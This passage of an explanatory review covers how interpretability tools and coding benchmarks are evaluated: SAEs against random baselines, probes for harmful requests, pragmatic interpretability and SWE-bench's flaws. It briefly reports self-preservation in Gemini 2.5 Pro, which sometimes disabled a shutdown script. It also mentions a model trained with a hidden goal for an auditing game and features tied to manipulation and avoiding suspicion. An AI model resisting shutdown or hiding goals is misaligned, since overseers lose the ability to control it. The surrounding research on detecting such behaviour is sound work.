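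Adebayo and colleagues concluded that every explanation method ignores some changes to the model or the data, and that a user should reject a method if the task depends on one of those changes. For example, someone debugging a classifier can't use a map that looks the same for a working classifier and a random one.

Three years later, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depended on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The maps for the random and trained networks would then be alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each picture contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon,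 and only one determined the correct label. Guided BackProp highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, and it did about as well as the plain gradient.

This refutes the claim that Guided BackProp's output never depends on the model. It is less useful to somebody debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs, because on those Guided BackProp's output stayed the same while the gradient map changed. Yona and Greenfeld still hold that an explanation must depend on the model, but worry that a carefully designed version of the test is too easy to pass. Both methods pass their version, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

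### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The same question came up again with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j \mathbf{d}_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

The encoder calculates the amounts $z_j$, and the decoder stores the directions $\mathbf{d}_j$. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept the model uses. They have no list of a real model's concepts to check against, so they rely on indirect scores. One is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages that activate a latent, describes what they have in common, and then tries to use the description to predict which words activate the latent. A high score means the description predicts the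 latent's behavior well.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of them. Some copies had entirely random weights, while others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word) at the input. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token had a consistent representation.

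In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. The noise control scored near chance, so the scoring procedure doesn't give everything a high score. SAE reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. In the smallest models, however, the random versions had clearly lower scores. An earlier Anthropic study also found that the scores separated trained from random networks in a one-layer model. A check on a small model therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will work on a large one.

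Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language itself. Most concepts are absent from most sentences, so the input may already be a sparse combination of features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$, which is still a sparse combination of the same features, but along different directions. An SAE could therefore recover these features even if the network had learned nothing. In toy experiments, small random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. It is not yet known which effect matters more in language models.

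Measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens did separate trained models from randomized ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In randomized models, latents tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference because a description like "activates on the word *file*" is easy to write and to check.

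### Partly random autoencoders on real models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the dictionary instead of the language model. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. These were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance in the data. Yet three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent.

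When every feature was equally common, the TopK sparse autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well while getting nearly the whole dictionary wrong.

Experiments on real activations from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B compared ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. One version had a fixed random decoder, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third could adjust its decoder directions only slightly from their random starting points. The best partly random version had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. The table gives three other scores for BatchTopK at a middle layer of Gemma. Sparse probing measures how well the single most relevant latent identifies a concept,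 and guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
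| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little too strong. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline does well on all of them. In 30 comparisons across both models, the trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each version had only three training runs, so there may be real differences in the remaining comparisons too. But the size of the advantage matters more here than its significance. In sparse probing, the trained SAE scores 22 points above guessing, and an SAE with a random decoder scores 19 points above.

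The causal editing result is harder to interpret because the version that matches full training can still adjust its directions. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, it can meet this limit and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. The score falls to 0.68 when the limit is 0.95, and to about 0.56 when the directions are completely fixed. Causal editing thus seems to reward some learning, although much less than a full dictionary of correct features would require. At a later layer of Gemma, it barely distinguished between the versions, which all scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

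### Four failures that call for different remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers have grouped several different problems under the same name. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model of the network, which should give the right answers to some set of questions. These might be what the network will output, or what it would output if somebody changed an activation. The average error of the explanation is

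$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big],$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The paper then distinguishes four failures:

- **Estimation error:** the result varies with the data sample, the random seed or the settings, or comes from an uncorrected search through many possibilities, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind has a large $L(e)$.
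- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations share the lowest $L(e)$.
- **Mismatch between quantity and claim:** the method measures one thing and the researcher draws a conclusion about another.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error through larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests. Statistics can also reveal misspecification, because $L(e)$ stays high however much data there is, but fixing it requires a different kind of explanation. Null baselines help mainly with a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made about it.

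One example is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a movie review is positive. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about sentiment. Researchers may want to conclude that the network has learned to work out sentiment, which is a different claim.

To test it, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making $B$ randomized copies of the network and training a new probe on each. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's accuracy on the trained network and $T_b$ its accuracy on copy $b$, then

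$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 copies, of which 3 do at least as well as the trained network, $\hat p = 4/101$, or about 0.04. The test is valid for any number of copies, but $\hat p$ can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than 20. Testing several layers creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as in the salmon study. With 12 layers and a Bonferroni correction, each layer would need $\hat p < 0.05/12$, which takes at least 240 copies.

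The paper applied the test to BERT, an older language model, using 100 randomized copies for comparison. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks at any layer. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "terrible" different vectors, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers contain this information too, but much of it was already in the input.

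A third experiment used probes that predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small Pythia model. It compared the model with copies that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38 percent. The trained layers raised it slightly, so that by the end the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. The later layers therefore add some location information to what the embeddings already contain. A comparison with copies that also had random embeddings could not have separated these two contributions.

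### When several explanations fit equally well

Non-identifiability is the failure that neither a null baseline nor more data can remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, copy $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To find the circuit responsible for the output, a researcher switches off all the nodes outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output stays the same.

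Keeping only $A$, only $B$, or both gives zero error, and testing more inputs would not distinguish these explanations. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between $A$ and $B$, because they are the same size and play identical roles. A method that reports "$A$ computes the output" has picked one of several equally good answers, and running it again may produce another.

A different experiment can show which explanation is right. If the researcher forces $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. Large networks also have redundant pathways, but researchers don't know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations. Until they do, the paper recommends reporting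 all the explanations that fit. For the toy network, this would mean saying that either node is enough.

Korznikov and colleagues note that mathematicians already knew that different sparse dictionaries can fit the same data under weak conditions. Without further assumptions, a good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right dictionary.

### How much the failures discredit

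Defenders of SAEs argue that these results discredit the scores, not the method. In a forum thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter blamed the evaluation methods and offered to bet that features from random networks would look much worse on inspection. Another pointed out that SAEs trained on random networks find many single-token features, which are the easiest kind to explain. The thread also quotes Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, in which researchers could make little sense of any random-network features that responded to more than one token.

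For random language models, this defense holds up well. Heap and colleagues' measurements show that the features are simpler, and they say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. Their results do disqualify a high average interpretability score as evidence of learned computation. The argument about single tokens works less well against Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs had latents for future deadlines and for words of kindness. But those SAEs were applied to a trained model, so the concepts may have been in its activations. The experiment shows only that finding them doesn't require a well-learned dictionary.

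The results on artificial data are a bigger problem for defenders of SAEs, because there the researchers could compare the dictionaries with the correct answer. Three of the four types missed more than 90 percent of the features, and defenders can't blame an indirect score for that. They can reply that real features are not independent random directions. They can also point out that TopK did much better, though it lost that advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again performed almost as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues fairly call their work a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs, but it leaves supporters without the evidence they had been relying on. Google DeepMind decided to put less work into SAEs based on a different kind of evidence, how SAEs performed on practical tasks.

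Defenders can also argue that a tool remains useful if the trained network scores above the baseline. The geography probe supports this, since its advantage over random copies is small but clear. A researcher can keep the probe and report only the difference, which is a form of calibration. This doesn't work for claims about learning based on the sentiment probe, because the test found no reliable difference. That probe could still sort movie reviews, since sorting them doesn't depend on where the information came from.

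A more general defense is that failures result from unstated assumptions. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods that divide a prediction among the input's features, including several kinds of saliency map. They trace many known failures, including failed sanity checks, to choices such as the reference input against which a method measures importance. In their view, an attribution has meaning only relative to such choices, so researchers should report them.

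Integrated Gradients fits this account. Its numbers add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a reference image, such as a black one. This is true of a random network too, so the method can accurately describe a network that has learned nothing. The mistake is to conclude from the outline in the picture that the network recognizes birds. Stating the assumptions helps much less for Guided BackProp on ordinary photographs, because its maps mostly show the structure of the image, which can be found without a classifier.

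## Tools that work less well than a cheaper alternative

A tool can beat every null baseline and still not be worth using because something simpler does the same job better. Researchers check for this by comparing the tool with the best available alternative on the same task, using the same information. This requires a task whose answers somebody can check, but not a list of the model's true concepts.

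The usual alternative to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a linear probe, which calculates a score $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ from an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, with weights $\mathbf{w}$ fitted to labeled examples. An SAE probe does the same with the SAE's latents, usually only a few of them. Both need labels, but the SAE probe also needs a trained SAE, which is expensive to produce. The encoder calculates the latents from the activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. An SAE can help only by presenting that information in a form that makes the right pattern easier to learn.

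### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether it does. Their interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs, and reasoned that a tool that would eventually serve ambitious goals should already be useful for something. They tested whether SAEs could help detect, from a chatbot's activations, that a user is asking for something harmful.

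They expected SAE probes to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation vector, including some that correlate with harmful requests only by accident in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents, such as ones for danger or violence, should learn fewer of these accidental correlations.

The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, which are texts meant to get past a model's safeguards. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as ones asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises, such as asking the model to repeat a request in capitals. There were 4,046 prompts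 for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The activations came from a middle layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, so it almost always scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

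Part of the loss came from information the SAEs lost in reconstruction, which mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, the AUC fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and by 0.0018 on new prompts of a familiar kind.

The SAEs had already helped by exposing a flaw in the data. While looking for latents that separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, the team found that one of the best responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the published scores understate what the SAEs contributed.

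### The same comparison on 113 datasets

One task might simply have suited SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 classification tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging grammar. They asked how much a practitioner who already has several ordinary methods gains by adding SAE probes. Suppose $B$ is the set of ordinary methods and $m^*$ picks whichever method scores highest on validation data. The gain is then

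$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big[m^*(B \cup \{\text{SAE}\})\big] - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big[m^*(B)\big].$$

An accurate SAE probe has $\Delta = 0$ if something in $B$ is equally accurate. This gain can also be negative, when an SAE probe scores best on the validation data but does worse on the test data. With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average gain was slightly below zero. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, a linear probe did better on average than SAE probes when some training labels were wrong and when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

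One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent was described as "mentions of living rooms", but it responded mainly to the English words.

The result also depended heavily on which baseline the SAE probes were compared with. When both kinds of probe used only the last token of a prompt, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of the tasks. That rose to 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes could use the whole prompt, and fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also had a good way to use it. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain it, or that the single dataset in that study may have been one of the few that favor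 SAEs.

The two studies agree but are not independent, because they share two authors and relied mainly on the same family of models. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give only a mild advantage in this kind of test.

### What Google DeepMind decided

People who say that SAEs "don't work" may mean that the tool is invalid, that it is dominated, or that it is a poor use of research time. A tool is invalid for a claim if its readings don't support that claim. It is dominated for a task if an alternative does the task at least as well without using more resources. It is a poor use of research time if researchers would probably achieve more by working on something else.

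The SAE probes were valid detectors of harmful requests and classified familiar prompts almost perfectly, but the linear probe was more accurate and took less compute. Smith and colleagues rejected a more ambitious claim, that SAE latents capture the true set of concepts inside a model. They thought current SAEs were far from doing this and doubted whether such a set exists.

The team's decision, though, was about how much to invest in SAE research. It gave lower priority to basic research "for the moment" but kept SAEs as one of its tools, chiefly for investigating puzzling failures. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but it did not advise everyone else to stop. It said its own probing results would not have been enough to justify the change. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them, and researchers kept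 finding defects in the latents. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

That argument about investment is reasonable, but it depends on how fast the tool is improving. A tool that is worse than the alternatives now can deserve more research if it will soon overtake them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing accuracy, but it was not statistically significant.

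### Whether the test was fair

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the study actually tested whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few sensible concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a classifier built on a few of those concepts might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and say they no longer know whether even an ideal SAE should outperform an ordinary probe. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of basic concepts, or the SAE may contain the right latents alongside equally clear latents for misleading patterns.

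Neel Nanda, who leads the team, replied that detecting harmful intent is one of the things people want such a tool for, so performing worse at it counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have been content if the SAEs had done slightly worse than the linear probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that they had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection weakens this last inference, but the linear probe is still the better choice for anyone who needs a detector. Marks regards a linear probe used only as a classifier as a non-interpretability method, and thinks its success should lower expectations for the whole field, not only for SAEs.

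A commenter on the study argued that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the one the benchmark's creators used to label the data. A linear probe learns the creators' concept from the labels, while an SAE that accurately found the model's own concept would be marked wrong wherever the two differ. The commenter proposed testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would better test whether SAEs reveal how a model works, but a company that wants to enforce its own definition of harm would still want the linear probe.

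Others think SAEs shouldn't be used for classification. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, points out that the negative results come from tasks in which somebody already knows the concept and can label examples of it. In discovery, the method has to find the concept. A linear probe for harmful intent can't be trained until somebody has thought of harmful intent, whereas an SAE produces its latents without being told what to find.

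The question-mark latent is a good example of discovery, because nobody had been looking for punctuation. But simpler tools can also be used for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to notice that, in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended in a period. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which would have led them to the same conclusion. But they already knew the answer, so this doesn't show that they would have found it as quickly without the SAE.

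A test of discovery is fairer when the investigators don't know the answer. Marks and others ran such a test, an auditing game in which teams tried to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. SAEs helped, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The Google DeepMind team later noted that a small part of that data openly discussed the hidden behavior, which made searching easier than it might be in a real case.

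Marks sees most of the potential value of SAEs in correcting a model when nobody has data that isolates the problem. He and his colleagues studied a classifier that relied partly on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They reduced this reliance without any examples labeled by gender, by inspecting the classifier's SAE latents and switching off those related to gender. Other researchers later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the demonstration less impressive, but thinks SAEs could still help where no list of words captures the problem. Researchers disagree about whether such cases are common. One reply was that a team willing to put that much effort into interpretability could usually collect the missing data instead.

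### Keeping an imperfect SAE by tracking its error

The change at Google DeepMind affected how other researchers saw SAEs. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso describes meeting people who told him SAEs don't work and implied he should study something else. He considers this an overcorrection, even though SAEs had not helped in his own research. He estimates that they still explain only about 80 percent of the variance in activations, but many of the concepts they find make sense.

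He points to a method that makes the missing part visible. Researchers write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error:

$$\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}.$$

When researchers trace which latents contribute to an output, they also trace the contribution of the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e}$. The latents may be a good account of that behavior if $\mathbf{e}$ matters little, but if it matters a lot, the SAE has missed something important. An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly on average can therefore still be useful for a particular output, and researchers can see when it isn't.

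The same idea improves experiments that change a latent. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, explain that replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once, the latent and the error. Adding the error back leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + D(\mathbf{z}'-\mathbf{z}),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are the latents before and after the edit. Any change in behavior now comes from the edit alone. It still may not show how the model normally works, because an edit can push a signal along a route that the unedited model doesn't use.

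### The case against mechanistic interpretability as a whole

Two months after the Google DeepMind study, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) used it in a much wider attack on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by working out what its internal parts do. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this to forecasting the weather by tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behavior into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, the model could probably be far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

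Hendrycks and Hiscott support this argument with the record of interpretability research. Pictures of what individual neurons respond to were often hard to interpret, and some saliency maps looked the same for random networks as for trained ones. A neuron in BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset responded to different kinds of sentences on another. Researchers spent months explaining how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that funders should plan on the assumption that the approach will fail.

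The compression argument is persuasive against a complete explanation of a large model, but an explanation of one behavior can be short and still useful, such as "This probe is detecting question marks." The argument from past failures is better suited to funding decisions, where a long run of disappointments is relevant even if each had a different cause. It still has two flaws: leaving out successes such as the cleaned dataset, and counting failures of validity, high resource demands and losses to a simpler method as the same kind of evidence.

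Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they favor representation engineering, which uses patterns of activity across many neurons to detect or change traits such as honesty. The success of linear probes fits this proposal well, since a linear probe also reads a pattern spread across the whole activation vector. That success conflicts with a general claim that a model's internals are too complex to be useful.

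### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team based a research policy on the lesson it had drawn from SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gives up complete reverse-engineering as the main goal and asks researchers to measure their progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task is a test on current models that shows researchers whether they are getting closer to a goal for future ones. For instance, researchers who want to be able to find hidden goals in future systems might train a model to have a known hidden goal and see whether colleagues can discover it.

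The team thinks it would have learned more about SAEs, and sooner, if it had worked this way from the start. It spent much of 2024 trying to improve the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and few active latents, although nobody knew how good the reconstruction had to be or what a slightly better one would allow people to do. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little in the first half of that year. Later work on practical tasks showed more clearly that SAEs were good for finding unexpected hypotheses, but worked less well than linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior) when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

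Under the new policy, researchers try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the assigned task, and the model then always complied, so they did not need an SAE.

In projects that start from a practical goal, researchers choose the proxy task before the method, which makes it harder to pick a task that favors a preferred tool. In exploratory projects, researchers can follow their curiosity for a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task afterward. Success on such a task can confirm an insight, but it is weaker evidence that a method beats its rivals, because the researchers may have chosen the task to suit what they found. The policy also warns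 that any proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only recognizes a model's explicit plans to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

Critics worry about what this policy will filter out. A commenter on the proposal argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution in advance. The team replies that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but that too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique from 2026, objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that never look inside the model, so work survives by outperforming those methods rather than by producing understanding. This is a real risk if every task is about detection or control, but a smaller one when the task requires understanding, such as predicting how a model will respond to an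 untried change.

### What SAEs have been used for since

The Google DeepMind team still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, a collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* that many researchers had begun using SAEs to study how models carry out complex behavior in several steps. Producing the collection required storing about 110 petabytes of data, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*. A team can evidently consider a tool worth supplying to others without wanting to spend its own time redesigning it.

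In 2026, developers also used SAEs to examine new models. Anthropic experimented with SAE features, alongside other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and estimated which features influenced the output. Some of these features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion." Even critics of SAEs recommend them for this kind of exploratory work. These examples show that investigators find the features worth consulting, but not that they would have missed the same behavior without SAEs.

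For known concepts, simpler methods still mostly outperform SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, where steering the original activations scored 84.5 and steering through an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. As an exception, Google DeepMind mentions a study in which SAEs detected personal information better than simpler methods, but did worse when all the text was in English.

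When the target is known, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe, or with direct steering if the goal is to control the output. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers want to discover concepts or study many different questions about the same model, because one dictionary can serve them all, which spreads out the resources needed to train it.

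## Benchmarks that lose accuracy as models improve

A benchmark can become less accurate as models improve, even if its tasks and scoring rule stay the same, because a defect that barely affected the scores of weak models may determine the scores of strong ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs released in 2023, is a well-documented case. OpenAI repaired it in 2024, abandoned it in February 2026 for a successor called SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew its support for the successor less than five months later.

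### SWE-bench and its first repair

Each SWE-bench task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where someone had reported a problem and a developer had fixed it. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. To pass, the model's fix must succeed on two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed on the old code and should succeed once the problem is gone. The second set already succeeded on the old code, and checks that the new code hasn't broken anything else.

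These tests make grading automatic, but the project's developers wrote them to check one fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this flaw and two others in the original benchmark. Some reports were too vague to show what the tests required, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or the version of Python. All three flaws could make models look less capable than they were. In 2024 OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then began to report scores on it when they released new models.

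### Sixteen percent of the tasks

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

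They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behavior the report didn't describe. In one case, a developer had fixed three problems at once, and the task describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 5.1 percent had other flaws.

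Since 59.4 percent of 138 is 82, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16 percent, were flawed. The true number may be higher because this review did not cover the other 362. A model that fails all 82 can score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent, even if it solves all the others. The table shows how the same 82 tasks affect models at three levels of ability.

| Score | Tasks failed | Share of failures on flawed tasks | Sound tasks still unsolved |
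|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 300 | 27% | 218 |
| 74.9% | about 126 | 65% | about 44 |
| 80.9% | about 96 | 86% | about 14 |

When models scored 40 percent, the flaw was tolerable because most failures were real and 218 sound tasks remained for a better model to solve. At the best model's score of 80.9 percent, about six in seven failures would come from flawed tasks, and only about 14 sound tasks would remain unsolved.

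However, 83.6 percent is not a strict ceiling, because a model may happen to choose the function name that the tests require or remember it from training. Tests can also be too lenient and pass a fix that doesn't work, which raises scores. OpenAI's review was poorly suited to finding lenient tests because it looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. A score of 80.9 percent could therefore include some tasks that the model didn't solve, in which case more than 14 sound tasks would remain unsolved.

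### Why contamination is worse than random error

The second problem was contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that its description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months.

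OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question each model for up to 15 turns to see how much the model could recall. A separate model judged how much task-specific information each tested model revealed, and for the worst cases another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models had memorized at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's identification number.

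This is good evidence that contamination exists, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it, because a model might recall a fix it could have written anyway. OpenAI says models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but doesn't estimate the total effect.

The missing number matters because contamination differs from one model to the next. Random grading errors that are equally common for every model shrink the gap between two scores but keep the order right, as with the language-model judges above. Contamination instead adds an amount $c$ that depends on what each developer used for training. If $\theta$ is the score a model would get without it, the difference between the scores $p$ of models A and B becomes

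$$p_A - p_B = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (c_A - c_B).$$

Adding more tasks from the same source does not shrink the last term. Suppose two models each solve 355 of the 418 sound tasks and would normally fail the 82 flawed ones. Both deserve a score of 71 percent. If one has seen the fixes and passes 31 of the flawed tasks, it scores 77.2 percent and looks clearly better. The comparison also penalizes whichever company was more careful about keeping test material out of its training data.

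If strict tests had been the only flaw, OpenAI could have repaired SWE-bench Verified again by deleting the 82 tasks. But that would have left only 56 of the 138 tasks that were hard for o3, and models may have memorized some of those too. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Its evidence supports dropping the benchmark for comparisons between leading models. The evidence is less damaging to the claim that models improved greatly after 2024, because 82 flawed tasks can't account for a gain of more than 16 points. However, contamination of the sound tasks may also have contributed to the gain.

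### SWE-Bench Pro, endorsed and then rejected

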